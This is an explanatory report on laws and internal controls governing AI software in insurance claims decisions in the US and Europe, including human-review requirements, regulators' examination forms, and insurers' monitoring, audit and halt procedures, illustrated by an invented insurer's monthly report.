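Laws that reserve only denials for clinicians may not cover decisions to pay less than the doctor billed. Suppose a doctor bills $180 for a complex visit and the insurer's software downcodes it to a simple one worth $120. Nobody has denied the patient anything, and disputing the difference may cost the doctor more than $60 in staff time. If the software does this to 10,000 visits, the insurer keeps $600,000.

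Indiana's law, in force since July 1, 2026, forbids insurers to use an automated process alone to downcode a claim on grounds of medical necessity unless a person has first reviewed the patient's medical record. According to Mondaq, any employee or contractor may do the review, but RISE Health says it must be a health care professional. If Mondaq is right, Indiana requires someone to read the record but doesn't require that person to be qualified to understand it, which is the reverse of Alabama's rule. Indiana also bars doctors and hospitals from using AI to submit a claim unless a provider or someone else involved in preparing the claim has reviewed it.

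A broader Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0568*, applies to policies issued or renewed from January 1, 2028. It prohibits downcoding by any automated tool that "bypasses the evaluation of information" the doctor submitted. That wording alone might allow software that reads the doctor's notes before lowering the payment, but RISE Health reports that the act also requires a person to check every downcoding decision against the American Medical Association's billing guidelines. This requirement fits the intention of the sponsor, Representative Chung, who says in Illinois House Democrats' *Chung's Transparency in Downcoding Act Becomes Law* (2026) that technology has no place in evaluating an insurance claim and that "real people" should do it.

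### Medicare Advantage and employers' own plans

State insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, which follows federal rules. Since January 2024, those rules have allowed its insurers to use algorithms in coverage decisions, but a decision about medical necessity must be based on "the circumstances of each specific individual". A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review any denial for lack of medical necessity.

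Under this rule, an insurer could not stop paying for a patient's nursing care on day 17 merely because half of similar patients had gone home by then. It could still use such an estimate to decide when to review her case. The rule came too late for Gene Lokken, who lost his coverage in July 2022. The federal government proposed further safeguards on AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025, and said only that it would keep considering whether to regulate. (It is also testing AI in traditional Medicare, through WISeR.)

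Medicaid's rules are older and simpler. According to KFF, they don't mention AI, but they require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny services in a managed care plan.

The largest gap concerns people who get insurance through work. Many employers pay their staff's medical claims themselves instead of buying insurance, and hire an insurer to run the plan. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), governs these self-insured plans and exempts them from most state insurance laws. KFF expects the exemption to cover state rules on AI in claims review, and says most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans.

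Two neighbours in Seattle could have the same insurer, with the same software reading their requests and the same clinician signing both denials after 40 seconds. Washington's law would protect the neighbour whose small employer buys insurance, but probably not the one whose private employer self-insures. Their insurance cards don't have to show this difference.

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but KFF notes that the government has not yet explained what this means when software is involved. Employers must also act in their members' interests and monitor the companies they hire, a duty that has rarely had much effect on health plans. The Labor Department's case against UMR shows that federal law can apply to automatic denials in these plans, but the settlement did not define how much a person has to do.

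### The federal attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration wants to stop states from regulating AI in ways it considers burdensome. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order that calls for legal challenges to state AI laws that conflict with federal policy and threatens to withhold some federal grants from states with such laws. The Justice Department set up a task force for the legal challenges in January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026).

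The National Health Law Program points out that an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to override it. The administration has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, while leaving states free to enforce general consumer protection laws. KFF says it is unclear whether rules on AI in health coverage would survive.

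Little had come of this by the summer. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order. A draft bill in the House had met strong criticism from both parties. States meanwhile kept legislating, and by late October they had adopted 280 of the more than 1,500 AI bills introduced in 2026, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures reported by Claims Journal. Deepfakes were the most common subject of the new laws. Some legislatures held back, including Oklahoma's and Florida's.

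If Congress bans state "AI laws", the rules that regulate people instead of software may be the most likely to survive. Utah's independent-judgement clause and Iowa's new requirements about who may deny a request don't mention AI, so the ban would be hard to apply to them. It could more easily override Washington's requirements on how AI must use patient data, or Iowa's sole-basis clause.

### Home and car claims

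The laws described so far apply to health coverage, so they don't help a homeowner whose insurer refuses to pay for a damaged roof. Florida's House Bill 527 would have applied more widely, allowing insurers to use AI only as an aid in handling claims and prohibiting decisions to pay or deny based solely on AI. Mondaq reports that the bill died in the Rules Committee in March 2026, and HPPR also lists Florida among the states that held back.

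If Mondaq's summary is exact, the bill would have stopped software from either paying or denying claims on its own. That would have been a mistake for small claims, because human review can cost more than the insurer would lose by automatically paying some claims it shouldn't. A law limited to denials and reduced payments would protect claimants without delaying claims that software would pay in full.

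In Texas, by contrast, the insurance department reminded insurers in June 2026 that existing laws on unfair practices, discrimination, claims settlement and market conduct also apply to decisions made or supported by AI (Commissioner's Bulletin B-0003-26, as described in Zaid, 2026). An insurer that wrongly blames a hail-damaged roof on old age therefore can't use its software as an excuse. But the bulletin only restates existing law, so it doesn't give the homeowner a right to have a person look at the photographs before the insurer refuses to pay.

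### Europe's right to a human decision

In European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies to all types of insurance, and refusing a substantial claim would normally have such an effect.

As an exception, a company may automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it with suitable safeguards. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The limits are tighter for health data, which an insurer can generally use for a fully automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial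 public interest.

Germany has used the option to make a national law for insurance. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act allows fully automated decisions on claims in two situations. The first is when the claimant gets what she asked for. The second is when the software applies binding fee rules for medical treatment, even if this reduces the payment. If it does, the insurer must tell the claimant, no later than when it notifies her of the reduction, that she can contest the decision and have a person look at it.

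Like the American practice, the German rule lets insurers automate approvals, but it also deals with underpayment. Suppose a customer claims €300 for her dog's treatment and the software pays €180. She hasn't received what she asked for, so the insurer can't rely on the first situation. It would need another exception, such as the automated decision being necessary for the contract, and she could then demand a human decision. This problem doesn't arise when Allianz pays its fully automated German pet claims in full.

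The word "solely" creates the same problem in Europe as in Iowa, but European authorities have done more to address it. Guidelines that EU data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 state that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about a bank that refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the applicant's score. The court held that calculating the score could itself be the automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, even though the bank made the formal refusal.

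The SCHUFA ruling comes close to treating whoever or whatever effectively makes a decision as the legal decision-maker. By the same reasoning, a fraud score from an outside vendor could be a fully automated decision if an insurer's staff nearly always followed it. However, the case was about credit, and an insurer could reply that its staff weigh the score against other evidence. Its override records would then matter, though they are ambiguous.

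The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not claims handling or any use in home, car or pet insurance. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities, or those acting for them, use to grant or withdraw essential benefits and services, including health care. This could apply to some decisions by public health insurers.

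For listed systems, a company must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let them disregard or reverse its output and help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. An applicant for life insurance will then gain protections under the AI Act that her family won't have when they claim on the policy, although the GDPR applies to both.

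### The cost of review and the value of a signature

The main objection to mandatory review is that it costs money and slows decisions down. LegiPlex's summary of the Oklahoma bill includes the argument that strict rules could reduce efficiency, and Alan Muney defended PxDx at Cigna on cost grounds.

In a hypothetical example, a health plan receives a million requests a year and would deny 100,000 of them. If a clinician costs $150 an hour and spends 12 minutes on each denial, the reviews take 20,000 hours and cost $3 million, or $30 per denial. If each review takes 30 seconds, the total falls to about 830 hours and $125,000. A rule that permits such quick sign-offs therefore costs insurers little, and most of the expense comes from requiring a careful reading. A $30 review is a small expense compared with an $8,000 procedure, but for a $50 blood test, the insurer might find it cheaper to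 pay the claim than to deny it after a careful review. That is good for the patient but may raise premiums if many of those tests were unnecessary.

The objection that human review causes delay is weaker when software can still approve requests, because only patients who might be denied have to wait for a clinician. Washington also requires an insurer with enough information to decide an ordinary electronic request within three calendar days, excluding holidays, and an urgent one within one day. Iowa's specialist rule could be harder to satisfy, because a plan may have few reviewers in a rare specialty, and a backlog would tempt them to sign decisions quickly.

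The opposite criticism is that a required signature is little proof that a doctor reviewed the claim. Cigna's medical directors already signed the PxDx denials, so a law that required only a doctor's signature would not have prevented them. The National Health Law Program fears that federal pressure will lead states to adopt "less meaningful reforms" that insurers can easily evade.

Alabama's law already looks vulnerable. One clause lets an insurer satisfy its duties through an attestation by an authorized representative, who may rely on the company's internal policies and its vendors. Read literally, this includes the duty to have a clinician make each denial. The state can still investigate, but its first remedy is a plan to correct the insurer's procedures. If the insurer repeats the violation often enough to show a general business practice, the state can fine it up to $5,000, which is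 less than the price of many procedures the insurer might have refused to cover. The state can also suspend or revoke the insurer's licence for such a practice, which is a far more serious threat if insurers expect the state to do it.

Other legislatures have considered requiring more than a signature. A Louisiana bill would have required the signature of a physician "who personally reviewed the medical record", but the state Senate withdrew it in May 2026. Pennsylvania's House Bill 1925 would require the reviewer to read the clinical records, document her assessment and exercise judgement independent of the AI. Legislators set it aside that same month without rejecting it. Washington's insurers will have to report the percentage of their denials made with the help of AI, but that figure won't show how often a clinician disagreed with the AI.

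A documented assessment is harder to fake than a signature because it has to mention the patient's condition. But a language model can write a plausible one in seconds from the same summary that misstated the physiotherapy letter. To find out whether the clinician had read the records herself, an inspector would still need the computer log showing whether she opened them and for how long.

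## Controls and monitoring inside insurance companies

US regulators have started asking insurers for evidence beyond the signature on a denial, which doesn't prove that anyone read the file. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on AI that each state's insurance department can issue to the companies it supervises. Roughly half the states have adopted it, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

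The bulletin adds few new requirements. Insurers must follow existing insurance law when AI makes or supports a decision, and the NAIC expects them to have a written programme of controls in proportion to the risk. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), from Wisconsin's Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, also refers companies to principles the NAIC adopted in 2020, which include fairness, accountability and transparency.

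An insurer can write such a programme without changing how its staff work. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC's AI working group in August 2026 that when he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. He had not seen much documentation, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2026). AM Best doesn't collect this information systematically, so his account is an impression from conversations, though he talks to many insurers.

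### What examiners ask about people

The NAIC has also written a set of forms for state examiners, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Examiners can use them to count an insurer's AI systems, review its programme of controls, and ask about its high-risk models and their data.

Under Version 5.0, published in August 2026 as the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, an insurer must explain whether a human is in the loop for systems that directly affect consumers, whether the volume is high, how it finds and fixes errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. These answers are most useful together. Suppose an insurer has people review all 60,000 of its denials each year but has cut the number of reviewers from 30 to 10. If each reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for reading, the time available per denial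 has dropped from 45 minutes to 15.

The insurer must also classify each high-risk model as automating a decision, augmenting it (suggesting an answer to a person) or supporting it (providing information only). Only the first two count as having a direct consumer impact. An AI summary that lists a requirement as unmet but doesn't recommend a denial could therefore count as support. That would be hard to reconcile with the December 2025 NAIC minutes, in which the working group rejected a request from the American Council of Life Insurers to exclude algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions.

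Twelve states began testing the forms in March 2026. Some used them in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as separate questionnaires. The working group's August update describes the pilot's progress but doesn't report what the states learned about human review at any insurer. The pilot's visible result is better forms. NAIC staff revised the questions after hearing from participants, added guidance on models that directly affect consumers, and made the request for a list of models explicit, according to their summary of changes to the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*.

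A later draft, version 7.0, would also have examiners consider whether reviewers have real authority to reverse a decision and use it, whether they are qualified to evaluate the software, and whether the insurer can show that the review works, for example with figures on how often reviewers override decisions or pass cases to someone more senior. According to The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), examiners would also request documents to check what managers tell them. The working group planned to present this version for adoption at the NAIC's meeting of November 14–17, 2026.

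Asking for override rates is better than asking whether a human is in the loop, but override rates are ambiguous without the catch rate. Version 5.0 has no question about the catch rate.

Version 7.0 also lets regulators exclude rule-based systems and other fixed formulas from their questions, on the grounds that regulators already see these models when insurers file their rates. This reasoning holds for pricing formulas but not for a list that matches tests to diagnoses, like Cigna's PxDx, which isn't used to set rates. An examiner who excluded all fixed rules could therefore miss a system that denies hundreds of thousands of claims.

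### The European opinion

In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management*, which explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. The opinion matters for claims because the EU's AI Act does not list claims handling as high-risk. Its topics include record-keeping, explainability and human oversight, according to EIOPA's announcement (2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that insurers should define everyone's role clearly and document their controls for as long as a system is in use.

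EIOPA's draft opinion suggested that an insurer that can't fully explain a system's output might compensate with measures such as human oversight, according to Mondaq's *EIOPA consults on draft opinion on AI governance and risk management*. Human oversight can compensate only if the reviewer can judge the case without the explanation, as a fraud investigator can by interviewing the claimant. A handler who sees only an unexplained fraud score has no way to check it.

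### Registers and review boards

An insurer has to know which AI systems it has before it can control them. Allianz registers every use of AI at an early stage, and assesses each one for legal compliance, privacy, data quality, security and performance at every stage until the system is retired. It also bans some uses, such as emotion recognition to assess employees. Its top management has an advisory board on data and AI.

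A register goes out of date when staff start using a tool for a purpose other than the one registered. In Imsirovic's description, a pilot works, more people begin using the tool, and the company realises only later that it never adapted the process around it. An insurer might register a summary tool as a way to save typing and find a year later that reviewers read the summary instead of the file.

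A court has ordered UnitedHealth to disclose the members of its AI Review Board and the board's reviews of nH Predict. In a Stanford policy brief on AI in health insurance, Mello and colleagues mention 1,000 AI tools at "one large insurer" and consider meaningful oversight of so many unrealistic. They link to a Wall Street Journal report on UnitedHealth that counts 1,000 "use cases", and one tool can have several use cases.

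They are probably right if every use gets equal attention. A board that meets for two hours a week, 50 weeks a year, would have six minutes for each of 1,000 uses. But if only 50 of them affected claims decisions, the board could spend an hour on each of those and still have about three minutes for each of the others. Imsirovic proposed five factors for deciding which systems need the most scrutiny: how important the decision is, how much the system does on its own, whether the company can explain the result, how quickly the system can change, and how much the insurer depends on an outside supplier.

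### Limits and routing

The first control on a claim is the software's authority limit, which stops it from making a large payment by itself. An insurer should enforce the limit in its payment system, because an AI agent may misapply a written instruction. This is becoming more important as agents gain more ways to make payments. Imsirovic cited a review by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, which found that the number of servers through which AI agents can make payments had grown from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

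Someone can get around a limit on each payment by splitting a $900 vet's bill into two $450 invoices. The insurer can prevent this by applying the limit to the combined total of a customer's claims for the same illness or event. A daily cap on the software's total payments would limit the losses from a fault that makes it overpay thousands of people, but it wouldn't catch underpayments, because they lower the total. For those, the insurer needs a separate rule that sends a claim to a person whenever the software would deduct more than the policy's ordinary deductible.

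Next, the insurer sends claims to people when the software's confidence is low, as Allianz does. This protects customers from guesses, but the software can still make mistakes with high confidence. Mello and colleagues point out that training data may not reflect recent changes in coverage rules, and that medical records often lack facts such as whether a patient has help at home. Software trained on last year's rules may assign high confidence to an answer that is now wrong.

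To check whether the software is overconfident, the insurer can have staff decide a random sample of the claims it rated with high confidence. If the software's confidence rating is 98%, a sample of 300 should contain about six mistakes. If staff find 15, the software is overconfident, and the insurer should send more of its cases to people. When the queue is long, managers may be tempted to send fewer, because lowering the confidence required for automatic payment clears the queue immediately. The insurer should therefore treat any change to that threshold as a change to the software's authority to decide claims.

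### What the reviewer sees first

Even when a person reviews a claim, software may determine the outcome by selecting what that person reads. To prevent this, Mello and colleagues propose that the medical professionals who assess complex requests should not see AI-curated summaries or AI recommendations to deny.

The paper acknowledges that this would save less time, but doesn't estimate how much less. Suppose a health plan sends 200,000 complex requests a year to clinicians, who take 15 minutes to review each file without a summary and 6 minutes with one. Removing the summaries would add 30,000 hours of work a year. At $150 an hour, that would cost $4.5 million, or $22.50 per request, and patients would wait longer unless the plan hired more clinicians. The cost looks reasonable for an $8,000 procedure, but much less so for a blood test.

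Reviewers might also do worse without AI summaries. A hospital record can run to hundreds of pages, and a tired clinician may miss a letter that software would have found. The insurer could test this by giving summaries to a random half of its reviewers, planting the same errors in both groups' files and comparing how many each group corrects.

The clinician might keep much of the benefit of both methods by reading the records and writing down her view before opening the summary to see whether she had missed anything. The Dutch insurance physicians worked in this order and mostly kept their own answers. But this takes at least as long as working without the summary. A faster option is a search tool that shows the reviewer every mention of physiotherapy without judging whether the patient has had enough of it. Such a tool would have failed in the back-pain example, where the software misread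 the scanned letter, unless it also listed the documents it could not read reliably.

Reviewers also need to know what kinds of mistakes to expect. When Mello and colleagues assessed AI tools at Stanford Health Care, they found that some of the staff who prepare coverage requests had a very limited understanding of generative AI. They suspect the same is true of insurers' claims staff, who often lack clinical training and work under extreme time pressure. A reviewer who doesn't know that a language model can invent a date has little reason to check it against the original.

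### Recorded reasons for overrides

If reviewers record why they overrode the software, the insurer can tell whether the software misread a document, applied an outdated rule or lacked information. The insurer can also spot reviewers who reduce payments for no good reason.

But the form itself can discourage overrides. If a reviewer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, accepting is easier. Three extra minutes per override is a lot when she has ten minutes per file. A fairer rule is to require a short reason for every adverse decision, whether or not the software recommended it, citing the document the decision was based on.

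Imsirovic thinks an insurer should be able to show an example in which a person challenged the software's result, changed it or stopped the process. An insurer whose software makes 10,000 recommendations a month could easily find one good example even if its reviewers approved almost everything without reading it. Examiners would learn much more by choosing the files themselves.

### Checking decisions afterwards

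Nobody sees an automated payment before it goes out, so the insurer has to find mistakes by reviewing some of the payments later. The reviewer should decide the claim from the original documents without seeing what the software paid. If she sees that it paid $180, she will probably look for reasons why $180 is right.

A simple random sample of automated payments can include too few of the ones that matter most. If 1,000 of 20,000 automated payments were for less than the customer claimed, a sample of 200 will contain only about ten of them. The insurer should draw a separate sample from the reduced payments instead of relying on complaints to find errors.

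Seeded cases are test files with known right answers, used to check the reviewers rather than the software. The best ones are probably copies of real mistakes with the names and dates changed. The results can be worthless if reviewers know which files are tests. A test customer with no payment history is easy to recognise, and colleagues will warn each other about a file they have seen before. The system also has to stop each test before it produces a real payment or letter.

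Managers should tell staff that test files exist and be careful about using the results to punish individuals. If each reviewer gets only eight test files, one who normally catches 60% of errors has about a 17% chance of catching three or fewer. A reviewer who fears the tests may also start objecting to everything that looks slightly odd, which raises her catch rate but delays honest claims.

Allianz's published account of its AI controls does not mention blind re-review or seeded cases. The company may well use them, but the dashboards it describes measure something different from what those two checks measure.

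### Stopping the software and raising its limits

When these checks find a serious fault, someone has to be able to switch the software off. For AI agents, Imsirovic recommends a kill switch that returns the process to a safe state and a log that lets the company reconstruct what the agent did. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared this with planning for the sudden loss of a key employee.

Her comparison explains why a halt can fail in practice. If software settles 20,000 claims a month and a person needs ten minutes for each, halting the software would add about 3,300 hours of work a month, enough for roughly 24 more full-time staff. A manager without those people will hesitate to order the halt. It helps to have a partial halt, in which the software continues to pay claims in full but sends every reduction and doubtful case to staff. The insurer should rehearse the partial halt on an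 ordinary day, before it needs one after a storm.

Stopping the software also doesn't help people whose claims it has already decided. The insurer needs records of which version of the software handled each claim, so that it can find the affected customers and pay them what it owes. Paying later is enough for a pet owner who was underpaid by $120, but it can't make up for the weeks a patient went without treatment.

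The last control is approval before the insurer raises the limit on automated payments. Suppose its software has paid claims of up to $500 accurately for a year, and managers want to raise the limit to $1,000. The year's audits contain no automated payments between $500 and $1,000, so they are weak evidence about the new range. The insurer could first run the software on claims in that range while staff decide them without seeing its answers, and then compare the decisions. The person who approves the change shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the savings.

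Changes that don't affect the dollar limit can matter just as much. Imsirovic gave an example from cybersecurity, in which the UK AI Security Institute let AI models use ten times as much computing on multistep attack scenarios and their performance improved by 59% without retraining. He argued that approving a model may not be the same as approving the way a company uses it. Wider permissions, new tools or a supplier's update can change what a claims agent does. Under version 7.0 of the NAIC's forms, examiners could ask which of these changes trigger a new approval or test.

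### When software learns from accepted mistakes

Allianz's dashboards compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes to detect deviations early. Their usefulness depends on what counts as an outcome, which Allianz doesn't specify. If the outcome is an independent finding of what the policy covered, a mismatch reveals an error. If it is the handler's final decision, the dashboards mostly measure whether the handler agreed with the AI.

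The hypothetical reviewers became less careful, and their overrides fell from 780 to 432 per 10,000 recommendations. A dashboard that measures the software's accuracy by how often its recommendations match the final decisions would therefore show a rise from 92.2% to 95.7%, even though the software was right 90% of the time in both years.

Uncorrected errors do more damage if the insurer also trains the software on the resulting decisions. Mello and colleagues warn that the tools may get worse when staff fail to correct wrong outputs, because the underlying models learn from what users accept.

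Suppose a model wrongly recommends denying 1,000 similar claims for dental treatment in dogs. Reviewers correct 600 of them, so the records contain 600 payments and 400 denials. A new model that learns from these records to recommend the more common outcome will recommend paying such claims. If reviewers correct only 300, the records contain 700 denials, and the new model repeats the mistake. Appeals make little difference. If one in ten of the 700 customers appeals and wins, the records still contain 630 denials and 370 payments. In this simple case, the new model avoids the old one's mistake only if reviewers catch more than about half of the wrong denials.

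Testing the new model on the same records would not reveal the problem. The model would match 70% of the recorded outcomes for these claims even though all its answers were wrong.

Software that predicts whether appeals will succeed can go wrong in a similar way. Mello and colleagues point out that such a tool may base its predictions on the insurer's past decisions. If the insurer has usually rejected appeals over a certain treatment, the tool would predict that new ones will fail too, giving the insurer a reason to keep denying the treatment.

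To measure an AI's accuracy, an insurer has to record how each claim was decided. Decisions that a person made before seeing the AI's recommendation and blind re-reviews are independent evidence. A recommendation that someone accepted with a click is much weaker evidence, even though it may look identical in the database. Insurers will always have far fewer independent decisions than accepted recommendations, so they may still need the accepted ones for training, but they should at least measure accuracy only on the independent ones.

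### A monthly report

Larkfield Mutual is an invented home and pet insurer. Its software pays claims of up to $500 in full by itself. For all other claims, it makes a recommendation and a person decides. In October 2026, the company decided 24,000 claims. Staff decided 10,800 of them, including 4,000 that the software had recommended denying or reducing. The "usual" column gives the average of the previous 12 months.

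| Measure | October | Usual | Inquiry if | Inquiry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that software paid alone | 55% | 53% | It changes by 5 points | No |
| Automated payments found wrong in blind re-review | 5 of 300 | 4 of 300 | 11 or more | No |
| Recommended denials and reductions that staff reversed | 182 of 4,000 (4.6%) | 6.5% | Below 5% | **Yes** |
| Recommended full payments that staff cut or refused | 272 of 6,800 (4.0%) | 4.1% | Above 5% | No |
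| Seeded wrong denials that staff corrected, last three months | 41 of 100 | 60 of 100 | Below 50 | **Yes** |
| Seeded wrong payments that staff corrected, last three months | 62 of 100 | 60 of 100 | Below 50 | No |
| Adverse decisions where the reviewer opened the original documents | 71% | 90% | Below 85% | **Yes** |
| Files per reviewer per day | 41 | 33 | Above 38 | **Yes** |
| Accepted denials and reductions found wrong in blind re-review | 12 of 200 | 9 of 200 | 15 or more | No |
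| Appeals that customers won | 27 of 60 | 24 of 58 | Above 60% | No |
| Changes to models, thresholds or limits without approval | 0 | 0 | Any | No |
| Months since the last rehearsed halt | 2 | – | More than 6 | No |

The thresholds are a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. Larkfield tolerates errors in 2% of automated payments, an average of six in a sample of 300. If it opened an inquiry at seven errors, chance alone would trigger one in about four months out of ten. With a threshold of 11, chance triggers an inquiry in about one month in 25, and if the true error rate doubled to 4%, the sample would still trigger one in about two months out of three.

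A manager who looked only at automated payments and appeals would find nothing wrong in October. The four measures that did trigger an inquiry may have changed because three of Larkfield's 15 reviewers left at the end of September and the others took on their files. The remaining reviewers now open the original documents less often and correct fewer wrong denials, although they still catch wrong payments as well as before.

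The report can also help show whether reviewers are catching fewer errors or the software is making fewer. If reviewers mistakenly reverse 0.5% of correct recommendations, October's figures imply that about 400 of the 4,000 recommended denials and reductions were wrong, almost the same as usual. Reviewers would then have let through about 236 of them, up from 160. But the catch rate comes from only 100 test files, so the true increase could be anywhere from zero to about 200 wrong decisions a month. This is enough to justify an inquiry, but not to conclude that 76 more customers lost money.

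The inquiry should start with the almost 1,200 adverse decisions that reviewers made without opening the original documents. A second reader can decide a random 300 of them from the documents alone and compare the results with those from 300 files that reviewers did open. Meanwhile, Larkfield can borrow staff from another team to bring the caseload back to 33 files a day. The head of claims shouldn't be able to change the thresholds alone, because she could then end the caseload inquiry by raising its trigger from 38 files to 45.
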